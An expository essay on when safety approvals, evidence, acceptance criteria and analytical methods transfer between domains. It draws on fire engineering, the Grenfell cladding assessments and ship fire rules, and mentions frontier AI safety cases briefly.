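# Whether approval precedents and equivalence arguments transfer between safety-critical domains

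## Equivalence arguments, approval precedents and what can be carried over

Regulators of buildings, ships, reactors and aircraft regularly have to decide whether to approve designs that nobody has built before. An applicant can win approval for such a design with an equivalence argument, which claims that the design is at least as safe as something the regulator already accepts. The accepted system is called the reference system, and it may be a real system with years of service or a design on paper that follows every rule. The standard example is fire engineering, where designers compare an unusual building with one that obeys the building code. An applicant may also cite an earlier approval of something similar as an approval precedent and ask for the same decision.

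Equivalence arguments and arguments from approval precedents both spare the applicant and the regulator a calculation from first principles. They are harder to judge when the reference or precedent comes from another industry, where the users, environment, maintenance and accidents that people fear may all be different.

### Rules, objectives and safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the older way to assure safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport was to follow specific design rules. A prescriptive rule states what to build or do, such as that no point in a room may be more than a set distance from an exit. Such rules are usually public and clear-cut, and an inspector can check them easily. But they go out of date, and they give developers no reason to do better than the rule requires. Performance-based design starts from the objective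 behind the rule, for instance that everyone gets out before smoke fills the escape route. The designer may then exceed the permitted distance if they can show that the building still meets the objective.

After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. The alternative that emerged was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. Buhl and colleagues divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The scope matters most for transfer because it sets the conditions under which the argument holds, and even good evidence does not establish that the system is safe outside those conditions.

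EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006), written for European air traffic management, cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster for the view that a company produces a formal safety assessment primarily to assure itself that its operations are safe, and only secondarily to convince an authority. Safety cases are now widely used, but it is less certain that they work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because they are hard to write well and hard to review.

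### Safe enough, or no worse than before

An acceptance criterion is the measurable condition a system must meet for its risk to count as acceptable, and it comes in two forms.

With an absolute criterion, assessors judge the risk on its own. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs changes to railways, includes a numerical criterion. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the designer need not reduce the risk further after showing that the failure occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. Other authorities set no number and ask that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The British defence ministry, MOD (2013), explains that no activity is free of risk and that the burden of reducing a risk must be weighed against the activity's benefits and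 necessity. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* requires the applicant to make a compelling argument, with evidence, that it has taken all reasonable measures.

Under a relative criterion, a new risk is acceptable if it is no higher than an old one. The European railway regulation also allows this kind of comparison. A proposer may show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar reference system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". A proposer who departs from a code must show that the alternative is at least as safe, which is an equivalence argument with the code as the reference.

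Let *r*(N) be the risk of the new system, *r*(R) the risk of the reference, and *c* the highest acceptable risk. An absolute demonstration establishes that *r*(N) ≤ *c*. An equivalence demonstration establishes that *r*(N) ≤ *r*(R), which implies *r*(N) ≤ *c* only if *r*(R) ≤ *c* as well. Equivalence is attractive because nobody has to know either risk exactly. For example, if two buildings house the same people and are equally likely to catch fire, the designer can leave out both factors and compare only what happens after ignition. However, any mistake about the reference carries over in full to the new system.

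According to EUROCONTROL, a safety case for a change in air traffic control normally covers only the risks that the change creates or modifies. It relies on an assumption, or on separate evidence, that the situation before the change was at least tolerably safe. Sometimes no such evidence exists. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often evaluate AI systems against human or automated systems that no one ever formally certified. Even if a new system is no worse than its baseline, the baseline itself may not have been shown to be safe.

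A system can also pass an absolute test and still fail a relative one. European air traffic rules require, at a minimum, that risk not increase, and EUROCONTROL warns that reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable does not guarantee this. An operator could take every reasonable precaution with a new service, and it could still be riskier than the old one.

### What can move from one field to another

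Saying that an approval "carries over" can mean that the decision, the evidence, the acceptance criterion or the method of analysis transfers. Each needs different conditions to remain valid.

An approval decision is a legal act by which a particular authority permits a particular system, often with conditions. Other authorities have no duty to follow it unless a law or agreement creates one, but they may still give it some weight. Nuclear regulators, for example, have to consider whether to do so when an applicant presents an industrial certificate or a foreign licence.

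Evidence, meaning test results, analyses, failure records and years of operation, can be carried across a legal border because it is equally true on both sides, but it may not be relevant on the other side. EUROCONTROL sets strict conditions for reusing service experience. The old and new products must be identical or sufficiently similar, and so must their operating environments. The analyst has to take the old conditions of use into account. Earlier users must have exercised every function that the new safety claim relies on, so ten years without incident are not evidence about an emergency mode that no one used. A reliable system for reporting defects must have been running at the time, and the developer must have corrected the fault behind each reported failure or shown that it has no bearing on safety.

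Even an acceptance criterion that is only a number is tied to a unit of exposure and a type of system. The railway figure allows one failure in a billion operating hours. For a fleet of 10,000 units that each run for 5,000 hours a year, that is one failure in twenty years. For ten million domestic boilers that each fire for 500 hours a year, it is five failures every year. Even within the railway, the European Commission bars the use of its figure as an overall target for a country's network or for the design of purely mechanical systems.

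Methods of analysis transfer most easily, because using one doesn't commit an engineer to a particular conclusion. An engineer who learns to list hazards, build a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) or lay out a safety argument in one industry can do the same in another and reach the opposite verdict. Methods still rest on assumptions, however. Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety-case practice depends on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and that generative AI systems have none of these.

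In each of the following cases, from fire engineering to frontier AI, the question is which of the four was carried over. The four are easy to confuse. A regulator can adopt another industry's method without endorsing that industry's approvals, and an applicant can cite an approval without producing the tests behind it.

### The argument from analogy

Set out in steps, the reasoning that carries a finding of safety from one system to another looks like this:

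1. The reference system is acceptably safe.
2. The new system resembles it in every respect that matters to the hazard.
3. No difference between the two adds risk.
4. So the new system is acceptably safe.

Suppose a pressure-fitted safety gate in a family's kitchen doorway has kept a toddler out for a year, so the parents buy the same model for the top of the stairs. The first premise fails if the kitchen gate was never much good and the child never leaned on it. The second fails if the kitchen gate grips brick and the one upstairs has to grip soft plaster. The third fails because the bar that runs along the floor under this kind of gate is more dangerous at the top of the stairs, where an adult who trips on it falls down them instead of just stumbling.

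In the simplest version of this argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), a source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably or plausibly has that feature too. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy was his term for whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target. The negative analogy has two halves, which match the last two premises above: features that only the source has, like the brick wall, and features that only the target has, like the drop beyond the gate. An engineer who compares two systems has to look for both, and a list drawn up from the reference system's documents will tend to include only the first kind. An assessor should spend his time on the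 neutral analogy, because nobody has yet checked those items.

More similarities and fewer differences do not necessarily make an analogy stronger, because many similarities are irrelevant. The encyclopedia gives a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

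In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed a causal test for analogies. The two domains must share some observable features, those features must be causally connected in the source to the feature being inferred, and there must be no sign that the target lacks anything essential to that connection. Her critics answer that "essential" has no meaning until one knows what the analogy is for, which is a useful correction for safety work. The two gates are similar barriers to a toddler but not to an adult. A single verdict of "equivalent" would hide that difference, so the comparison has to be made separately for each hazard.

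Paul Bartha's 2010 version keeps the causal idea but loosens it. The arguer must first state how the known similarities are connected to the further feature in the source. This connection, called the prior association, determines which features are critical. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and the target must not be known to lack any critical feature. In safety, the first step is the demanding one, because somebody has to explain *why* the reference is safe. Without that explanation, a clean record gives no way to tell which features the new system has to share. The record may still be some evidence, since the encyclopedia notes that strong correlation can support an analogy when no one knows the cause. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties common to lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, inferred that pointed metal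 would attract lightning too, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Scientists use many analogies only to show that an idea deserves a test. An equivalence argument offered for approval has to meet a much higher standard, because it has to support putting people at risk.

No formula settles how much similarity is enough. The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the particular case warrant each analogy, and Bartha (2020) agrees with him that there is no universal formal schema. The European railway rules are consistent with this. They require the reference system to have similar functions and interfaces to the new one, and to be used under similar operational and environmental conditions. The proposer argues how similar the two systems are, and an independent assessor judges the argument. Where the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer has to show by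 other means that it reaches at least the same safety level.

### Precedent as fairness and precedent as evidence

An applicant who cites an earlier approval may be asking for the same treatment as the earlier applicant, or arguing that the regulator has already examined the matter and found it safe. These arguments are easy to confuse, but only the second is about risk.

Legal theory describes this difference as one between theoretical and practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an earlier decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made (who decided, who argued, what evidence they had and how much time) give good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if later courts must follow it because it has become part of the law, so common-law courts sometimes have to follow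 a decision they think is wrong.

Consistency is valuable because it lets people predict what an authority will do, and where two answers are equally defensible, fairness favours keeping the one already given. But, as the entry puts it, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." If an inspector once passed a fire door that jams, the next builder who is refused the same door may have a complaint about unequal treatment, even though the door is still defective.

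Court rulings also show which differences between cases matter. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because a consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. Another court refused to apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is far more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the decisions depended on whether the victim could have inspected the object.

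How much an approval shows about safety depends on what the authority examined, what conditions it attached and what has happened since. If the authority checked a design against a prescriptive rule, its approval is evidence of compliance, and evidence of safety only as far as the rule is a good one. If three authorities approved a product based on the same fire test, the second and third approvals add no new test evidence. All three decisions may be lawful and consistent with each other and still prove little about risk. The European Commission therefore requires that a reference system used in railway comparisons has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today.

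## A fire-engineered building: equivalence shown for one project

Fire engineers draw up their own reference system, so it can be almost identical to the new building. In the Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Methodologies of Fire Engineering*, the designer compares the part of the building that departs from the code with a compliant version of that part in an otherwise identical building. The two versions differ only in the departure and in whatever the engineer adds to make up for it. This comparison is much cleaner than one between two real buildings, and regulators have since adopted the method for ships. But the result applies only to the building being assessed.

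### From departure to approval

The building codes of Hong Kong, New Zealand and Singapore allow performance-based design as an alternative to their prescriptive rules. Under the Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Introduction to Fire Engineering*, designers may use performance-based design when they have "genuine difficulty in complying" with the rules. The Singapore Civil Defence Force's *Singapore Fire Safety Engineering Guidelines 2025* list deviations that designers cannot justify this way.

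The engineer starts by listing the departures. A single small departure may need only a short argument. *Departure from the Acceptable Solutions*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), gives the example of a building that complies except for a slightly longer walk to the exit. The designer could add smoke detectors where the rules do not require them, so that people start leaving earlier. If the building has a very high ceiling, the designer could instead argue that smoke takes longer to fill it. Several departures are harder to justify together because each can make the others worse. In an office with long walks and a narrow exit, for example, people reach the door late and then have to queue. The ministry expects calculations for such a case, and a review that becomes more demanding as the design does.

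Both of the ministry's arguments about the longer walk compare two times. The required safe egress time, or RSET, runs from ignition until the occupants have reached a place of safety. The available safe egress time, or ASET, runs from ignition until the conditions would leave a person unable to escape. The Singapore Civil Defence Force breaks the required time into stages:

RSET = detection time + notification time + reaction time + movement time

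Notification time is the delay between detection and the warning to the occupants. Reaction time, which Singapore calls pre-movement time, is how long they then take to start moving. Movement time covers walking, queuing or both. In the ministry's example, the extra smoke detectors shorten the first stage and the high ceiling lengthens ASET.

To find ASET, the engineer simulates a fire typical of the space's use and puts it in the worst credible place. In Singapore, an office fire follows a "fast" growth curve and a classroom fire a "medium" one. If the building has sprinklers, the fire grows until the second ring of sprinkler heads opens, and the engineer must assume that it then keeps burning at that size. ASET ends as soon as conditions breach any one of several limits. For example, the air below the smoke layer may not get hotter than 60°C, and people must be able to see more than 10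 metres at 2.5 metres above the floor.

ASET must exceed RSET by an adequate margin. The Hong Kong Buildings Department expects safety factors of 1.5 to 2.0 for normal scenarios, though the engineer may lower or drop the factor after showing that the design still works when one system fails. The department also warns against applying one factor to everything. Engineers can calculate detection and walking times fairly accurately, but reaction times vary widely. Engineers can also build in a margin through conservative assumptions, such as assuming that most occupants have impaired mobility when only some do.

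Sensitivity analysis then tests whether the design still works when conditions are worse than assumed. In Singapore's standard tests, fire blocks the largest or busiest exit, the first detector fails, a smoke fan does not start, or the fire grows one class faster than expected. Where people sleep, the Singapore Civil Defence Force may also ask about a smouldering fire that fills rooms with toxic gas but is too small to set off an alarm. For longer travel distances, it wants ASET to be at least 1.2 times RSET in this analysis.

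In Singapore, review starts before the main calculations, when the engineer submits a brief on the approach, methods and software for the authority to agree to in principle. The engineer then writes the full report and a manual for operating and maintaining the building. A peer reviewer checks both, and the authority may select the submission for audit. When the work is complete, another fire engineer inspects it. To avoid a conflict of interest, the owner rather than the design engineer hires and pays the peer reviewer, though the owner also wants the approval.

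### The same solution in an office and a hospital ward

This example and its figures are invented. An office floor has a 60-metre walk to an exit where the rule allows 45 metres. The workers walk at 1.2 metres per second, so the extra 15 metres take them 12.5 seconds. To make up for this, the designer replaces the alarm bell with a voice alarm that tells people what is happening and where to go. The voice alarm cuts their reaction time by 30 seconds, so they get out 17.5 seconds sooner than they would from a compliant floor with a bell.

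A hospital then proposes the same solution for a ward with the same distances. Staff move patients in beds and wheelchairs at 0.4 metres per second, so the extra 15 metres take 37.5 seconds. The voice alarm saves no time, because the nurses already respond to the bell at once and still need the same time to prepare their patients. Escape therefore takes 37.5 seconds longer than it would from a compliant ward.

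| Seconds | Compliant office | Proposed office | Compliant ward | Proposed ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Notification | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reaction | 90 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Movement | 37.5 | 50 | 112.5 | 150 |
| RSET | 217.5 | 200 | 292.5 | 330 |

The design changes the escape time by *d*/*v* − *s*, where *d* is the extra distance, *v* is a person's speed and *s* is the time that the alarm saves. In the office, the design shortens the escape time only for people who move faster than 15/30, or 0.5 metres per second. The office as a whole passes the comparison, but an employee on crutches who manages 0.4 metres per second would leave 7.5 seconds later than under the rule. The table also leaves out return trips in the ward, where a nurse who goes back for a second patient covers the extra 15 metres three times.

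The office and the ward are subject to the same rule, depart from it in the same way and use the same equipment, down to the model of loudspeaker. An approval letter for the office would therefore describe the ward's design accurately. But the two projects differ in their operating context. The office argument worked only because the people there could hear a message and walk, and the ward's designer would have to notice this.

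### What ties the result to the building

Factors other than the occupants can also reverse a result. The Hong Kong Buildings Department lists twelve aspects for detailed assessment, including the site, the building's form, ignition sources, management and the work of the fire service.

Geometry affects both sides of the comparison. A designer who relies on the high ceiling in New Zealand's example can't repeat the argument one floor up if the ceiling there is low. Smoke that spills over a balcony into an atrium draws in more air than smoke rising in the middle of a room, which makes it cooler but increases its volume. If a queue forms at the exit anyway, a longer walk may add no time to the evacuation, because the people who arrive later would have had to wait.

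A new tenant can change the fuel in a building. In Singapore's guidelines, a burning office releases 290 kilowatts per square metre and a burning shop 550, so a fire on a floor converted from office to shop would be nearly twice as intense over the same area. How fast a fire grows can also depend on management. The guidelines classify a fire on a theatre stage as "fast", or as "ultrafast" if nobody controls what the scenery and props are made of. Notification time depends partly on how quickly the building's managers can confirm that an alarm is real.

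In this kind of trade, the engineer replaces a protection that needs no upkeep with one that depends on the owner, so maintenance deserves more attention than it tends to get. A 45-metre corridor stays 45 metres long without maintenance, but a voice alarm needs power, working loudspeakers and someone to test them. If it fails and people have only a bell, the office workers in the example need 230 seconds to get out, which is 12.5 seconds more than on the compliant floor. Singapore therefore requires a manual with a maintenance plan, restrictions on use and instructions for later alterations.

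A design may also rely on firefighters arriving early, which works only if they can get close to the building and find their way in. Later alterations can make any of these assumptions false. Hong Kong requires a new assessment after any significant change in a building's form, its fire load or the kind of people who use it.

That last requirement limits the use of precedent, since an approval that does not cover the same building after a change of use can hardly cover a different building with a different use. The Hong Kong Buildings Department expects designers and the authority to agree on "all assumptions, inputs, limitations and acceptance criteria" case by case. This does not prevent a designer from citing an earlier project, but the citation does not replace the agreement.

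Singapore does more to help designers reuse earlier work. Its guidelines set out approaches to common deviations, such as extended travel distances, staircases that discharge inside the building and car parks with jet fans. The Singapore Civil Defence Force says these approaches are not mandatory and that designers should apply them with care, because buildings differ in layout, fire load and occupants. It provides the method and many of the acceptance criteria, but leaves each designer to produce the evidence.

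Previous use does count for simulation programs. If a program is new or has had little use in Singapore, the authority may ask the engineer to validate it against fire tests, past fires and other models. An established program can avoid some of that work. This kind of precedent is sensible because the same equations for smoke apply in every building, although the program will still give a wrong answer if the engineer describes the building incorrectly.

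### How safe is the compliant building?

The argument depends on the compliant building being safe enough to serve as a reference. Suppose smoke makes the office floor in the example impassable 300 seconds after ignition. The compliant version has an RSET of 217.5 seconds, so its ASET is 1.38 times its RSET, which is below Hong Kong's usual minimum of 1.5. The version that breaks the rule reaches exactly 1.5. In an ordinary project, nobody would work out the compliant version's ratio, because a building that follows the rule needs no such calculation.

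Real prescriptive rules are much the same. Legislators and committees wrote many of them in response to particular disasters rather than deriving them from a target such as a maximum number of deaths per building-year. When engineers treat a compliant building as safe, they rely on their profession's experience. People have put up similar buildings for decades, and when some caught fire, either the results were tolerable or somebody changed the rules.

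This is a reasonable basis for an ordinary office block or a row of houses, because there are many such buildings and they have had enough fires to expose a bad rule. It is a poor basis for a building type with few examples, a material that came onto the market five years ago, or an accident so rare that decades without one prove little. An engineer designing a 200-metre residential tower cannot take a reference building from guidance written for much lower blocks. The reference building would obey every rule, but no experience would show that the rules work at that height. A recent addition to the code may have the same problem, because the authority can accept a new material long before a serious fire has tested it.

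The required level of protection also changes abruptly between categories of building. British guidance has allowed an office with its top storey at 30 metres to go without sprinklers, while an otherwise identical one at 30.1 metres needed them. An engineer who can choose a reference building on either side of that threshold can make the same design look better or worse. Before looking at the calculations, a reviewer should therefore ask why the engineer chose that reference building.

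Engineers could instead judge the new building by an absolute criterion. Hong Kong allows this, but requires more calculation and expects the authority to agree to the inputs and acceptance criteria in advance. For probabilistic analysis, in which the engineer assigns frequencies to fires and reliabilities to equipment, the Hong Kong Buildings Department advises against an absolute evaluation unless good data and a clearly defined acceptable risk are available. It says that Hong Kong lacks such data and that no validated, reliable tools exist for calculating absolute risk, so it recommends a comparison with the compliant building. However, only an absolute figure would show whether the compliant building is itself safe enough.

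Researchers have begun to work on the missing figures. British engineers can already consult BSI's *Application of fire safety engineering principles to the design of buildings*, which gives guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, with both absolute and comparative criteria. In *Methodology for evaluating the safety level of current accepted design solutions*, Van Coile and Maeso (2016) proposed a way to work out how much safety accepted designs provide under the rules on fire spread between buildings, which generally specify a minimum distance for a given area of unprotected wall. In *Risk Tolerability Limits for Fire Engineering Design*, Mohan, Van Coile and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature, consulted fire safety professionals from several countries and proposed a framework for setting explicit limits on tolerable risk. Engineers were still proposing such methods in 2016 and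 2021, which suggests that people had rarely needed to know the safety level of a compliant building.

### When the errors cancel

The usual defence of comparison, that a model's errors apply to both buildings, holds for some errors. If the detectors in the example actually take 90 seconds instead of 60, both office totals rise by 30 seconds and the proposed design keeps its advantage of 17.5 seconds.

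An error in walking speed only partly cancels, because the distances differ. If the office workers walk at 0.6 metres per second, the extra 15 metres takes them 25 seconds and the advantage shrinks to 5 seconds. An error about the voice alarm does not cancel, because only one design has one. This is a concern because the whole case for the proposed office depends on the 30 seconds the alarm is assumed to save, and engineers find reaction time the hardest stage to predict.

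A cautious assumption can bias a comparison in favour of the new building. Suppose the engineer assumes that people who hear a bell hesitate for three minutes, and that a voice message halves the delay. In an absolute calculation, three minutes errs on the safe side, but in a comparison with a reference building that has a bell, it gives the new building's voice alarm a calculated saving of 90 seconds, enough to justify an extra 108 metres of walking.

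So the defence works for errors that affect both designs in the same way. Most errors do when the departure is small and the compensating measure is similar in kind to what it replaces. If a designer replaces one wide door with two narrow ones, any mistake about how crowds move through doors affects both versions. If the designer replaces a fire-resisting wall with sprinklers, the comparison depends on the reliability of the sprinklers and the strength of the wall, and a mistake about one has no bearing on the other. For direct substitutions of one component for another, the Hong Kong Buildings Department asks for a practical test instead of a full fire strategy.

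### Cladding tests and the walls nobody tested

In England, designers and manufacturers sometimes used a test of one external wall to justify an untested one. The industry called this a desktop assessment, or an assessment in lieu of test. The assessor argued by analogy, looking at test results for similar walls and judging whether the differences mattered.

The full-scale test, BS 8414, uses two walls at least 8 metres high that meet at a right angle. A stack of timber burns for half an hour in a chamber at the base, which imitates a room fire bursting out of a window. The wall fails if, within 15 minutes of the fire heating the lower sensors, a sensor 5 metres above the chamber records a temperature rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, by the time of the fire the document that set these criteria stated that a classification applied only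 to the system as tested. The limit makes sense because outer panels, air gaps, insulation and fire barriers affect one another, so foam that survives behind one panel may burn behind another that melts.

Kooltherm K15, a combustible foam insulation made by Kingspan, shows how far people stretched such results. In 2008 the BBA, a certification body, certified K15 as acceptable under the official guidance on insulation, although that guidance called for materials of limited combustibility on buildings over 18 metres. For years, inspectors from the National House Building Council (NHBC) accepted the foam on tall buildings because of that certificate. The BBA revised the certificate in December 2013 to state that K15 had passed for such buildings in only one construction, on a masonry wall. When NHBC told the government about the problem in the summer of 2014, it added that there was no reason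 to think the completed buildings were at risk and that Kingspan was carrying out more tests.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called that reassurance clearly wrong. It found that no number of further tests could have established that K15 was generally suitable for tall buildings. Each test could support only the wall on the rig, so for completed buildings somebody would have had to build and burn a replica of each system. Kingspan also asked the engineering firm Arup for a desktop report that would use three tests to describe the conditions any cladding system should meet. The report never appeared, and the Inquiry found it difficult to see how officials could have thought such a report was a satisfactory way to assess K15.

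In August 2014 the Building Control Alliance, an industry group, gave desktop assessment a more formal place. Its guidance note listed three ways to satisfy the rules for tall residential buildings: use materials of limited combustibility throughout, pass the full-scale test, or obtain a desktop assessment. The government's guidance had only two routes, and the Inquiry read the second as permitting combustible materials only if the system to be built had been tested. Brian Martin, the responsible official, welcomed the industry note because he thought it would clear up confusion about the official text, but the government never publicly endorsed it.

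Official guidance also applied an acceptance criterion to the wrong surfaces. "Class 0", a British rating for how surfaces behave in a fire, was primarily a standard for the linings of internal walls and ceilings, but the guidance used it for the outside of tall buildings. A former official could not explain to the Inquiry why anyone had thought it suitable. One of the tests behind the rating heats only the front of a small sample. If the sample is an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, the metal can shield the plastic, which melts and flows away without igniting, so the result does not show that the panel contains fuel. Earlier guidance had warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous even with a satisfactory surface rating, but the government dropped that warning in 2006.

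Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, burned in June 2017, and 72 people died. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* repeats its earlier finding that panels with polyethylene cores were the principal reason the flames spread so fast. That finding does not show that a desktop assessment caused the disaster. In its *Written Closing Submissions on behalf of the National House Building Council*, NHBC told the Inquiry that neither its own guidance nor the industry note had played any part in the choice of Grenfell's cladding, though it had an interest in saying so. The argument about K15 is a stronger case against desktop assessments because it does not depend on the Grenfell fire.

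Some evidence did transfer, but officials made little use of it. In 2001 government contractors tested a wall with similar polyethylene-cored panels at full scale. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry calls the results "startling", but they remained unpublished for many years. Towers with such panels burned in France in 2012 and repeatedly in Dubai. Martin believed that English guidance prevented the panels' use on tall buildings, although he knew that the industry disagreed about what the relevant paragraph meant. The fires abroad were a reason for concern in England even without an identical building there, because they showed that such panels can carry flames up a building. Differences between countries would have mattered more for a successful test, which shows only that one wall on one rig resisted one fire.

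After the fire, Dame Judith Hackitt reviewed the building regulations for the government and published her final report in 2018. Designing Buildings' *Hackitt review of the building regulations and fire safety, final report* says that Lord Porter, chairman of the Local Government Association, was disappointed that she had not recommended banning combustible materials and desktop studies. Hackitt replied that the guidance already allowed only materials of limited combustibility or fully tested ones. She was right on the Inquiry's reading of the official text, but the industry had been using a third option for four years.

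The government went further than she had, banning combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings and hospitals over 18 metres high from December 2018, with limited exceptions. A favourable desktop assessment could no longer justify using combustible cladding on those buildings. Under the government's revised guidance for the remaining assessments, an assessor must have sufficient relevant test evidence before starting and may not use an assessment to avoid a necessary test.

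## Building fire engineering applied to ships

Shipbuilders follow the fire rules in chapter II-2 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, maintains the convention, but the flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, normally approves the ship. A flag state may delegate the technical work to a classification society, which writes technical standards for ships and inspects them.

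Before 2002, IMO could respond to an unusual type of design by writing more rules. When shipyards began to build passenger ships with atriums, it added requirements for public spaces that span three or more decks in its *Special Fire Protection Systems for Large Open Multi-Deck Areas on Passenger Ships*. SOLAS regulation II-2/17, in force since 1 July 2002, is more general. According to the American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Alternative Design and Arrangements for Fire Safety* (2004), it lets designers depart from the prescriptive fire rules on any type of ship if they achieve an equivalent level of safety.

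The method for showing this came largely from building fire engineering. IMO's *Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements for Fire Safety* (2001) outline the analysis, but IMO tells designers to use them with an established approach to fire engineering. Its two examples of an acceptable approach are a series of technical reports from the International Organization for Standardization and the Society of Fire Protection Engineers' guide to performance-based design of buildings. IMO has since applied the same idea to other chapters of SOLAS in its *Revised Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements*.

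### Agreeing on the fires before calculating

The owner, builder or designer first sets up a design team that the flag state accepts. At least one member must know fire safety, and others may be naval architects, ship operators, surveyors or specialists in human behaviour. At the outset, the team chooses a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in its methods.

The team starts by describing the proposal in words. It defines the affected part of the ship both as proposed and as the rules would require, and lists the rules that the proposal affects. For each rule it records the functional requirement, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. It then identifies ways a fire could start and spread, and sorts them into localised fires, major fires that stay within the ship, and catastrophic fires that reach other ships or people ashore. IMO warns that the analysis will not consider any hazard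 the team misses at this stage, and the final design may then be inadequate.

The team selects the fires to analyse, sketches one or more trial designs and submits a report. The flag state must agree to the report before the team begins the quantitative analysis. This order makes it harder for a designer to pick the fires after seeing which ones the design survives.

Engineers then draw up a timeline for each chosen fire, covering ignition, detection, alarm, the crew's response and escape. They calculate how the compliant and proposed designs perform and compare the results. Because this is a comparison, IMO expects that one or two scenarios will often be enough. It also reasons that a design that matches the compliant one in major fires will match it in all lesser ones, but this does not always follow. If the new design relies on a smoke detector to close a fire door, a large fire may set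 off the detector almost at once, while a smouldering mattress may fill the corridor with smoke before the detector responds.

### From a safety objective to a temperature

IMO shows how to find an acceptance criterion with the example of a bulkhead, or internal wall, between a galley and the accommodation. The design team wants a number that tells it whether an unconventional bulkhead would stop a fire from spreading. It can find one in five steps:

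1. SOLAS has the objective of containing, controlling and suppressing a fire in the compartment where it starts.
2. One functional requirement that serves this objective is to separate the accommodation from the rest of the ship by thermal and structural boundaries.
3. The prescriptive rule for meeting that requirement calls for an "A-60" boundary between the accommodation and an area of high fire risk, such as a galley.
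4. The definition of an "A" class boundary includes a maximum temperature rise of 180°C at any one point, after 60 minutes' exposure to fire in this case.
5. One possible criterion is therefore that no point on the far side of the bulkhead may rise more than 180°C above ambient temperature during a 60-minute fire exposure.

If the cabin is at 20°C, the hottest point on its wall is allowed to reach 200°C. The designer can propose other materials or layouts that stay below this limit. The building guide supplies the general procedure, but the limit comes from the ship rules. The team assumes that whoever wrote the rule chose a sensible limit, so it never asks how hot a wall can get before endangering someone asleep behind it.

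This way of finding a criterion can miss hazards that the compliant design does not have. The SOLAS regulations are based on steel and require structural materials to be non-combustible, according to Stella Job in the trade site Reinforced Plastics. A plastic composite bulkhead might keep the cabin side below 200°C for an hour while its galley side burned and made the fire worse. IMO tells the team to consider effects outside the chosen criterion, such as structural failure or additional fuel for the fire, but the team has to identify them itself.

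Hidden fire doors raise a similar problem. *Advancing cruise ship innovation safely*, by the classification society DNV, describes an alternative design approved for new Royal Caribbean Group cruise ships. SOLAS requires such ships to have fire zones, called main vertical zones, which Danish rules cap at 1,600 square metres on any deck (Danish Maritime Authority, 2002). The company wanted large open areas for guests, so the designers put doors inside the walls. In an emergency, the doors move out and divide the space, and concealed equipment extracts smoke from each zone.

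A closed door could meet the same temperature limit as a fixed bulkhead. But a fixed bulkhead cannot jam halfway, so criteria taken only from the bulkhead would not cover whether the door closes. A team using them would have to add a criterion for how reliably the door closes, including when people or furniture are in the way.

### Escaping to another part of the ship

People in a building usually reach safety by going outside, but people on a ship may have to stay on board with the fire. IMO's *Amendments to the Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements for Fire Safety* (2016) define a "safe location" as an enclosed stairway or another main vertical zone. A passenger who reaches one has escaped the burning space but still depends on the ship to stay afloat and keep the smoke out.

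Abandoning ship takes much longer than leaving an office. Heinz, in *Cruise Ship Fire Safety Design and Recent Casualties*, gives this standard for the calculated evacuation time, in minutes:

1.25 (*A* + *T*) + ⅔ (*E* + *L*) ≤ *n*

*A* is the time people take to become aware of the emergency, *T* their travel time, *E* the time to board the lifeboats and *L* the time to launch them. Boarding and launching together may take no more than 30 minutes, and *n* is 80 for a large cruise ship. If they take the full 30 minutes, they account for 20 of the 80. That leaves 60 for the first term, which allows 48 minutes for awareness and travel. The standard allows ten minutes for awareness at night, so passengers have 38 minutes to reach their stations, compared with the 200 seconds it took to empty the invented office in the previous section.

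Part of the ship therefore has to remain usable long after the first people have escaped the fire. For larger passenger ships built since July 2010, Red Ensign Group's *Safe Return to Port* (2019) lists systems that must still work when fire has put any one main vertical zone out of service. These include the fire main, which carries water to the hoses, and communication systems. IMO's fire guidelines also provide for criteria on damage to the ship's structure, propulsion and ability to manoeuvre, and on harm to the marine environment.

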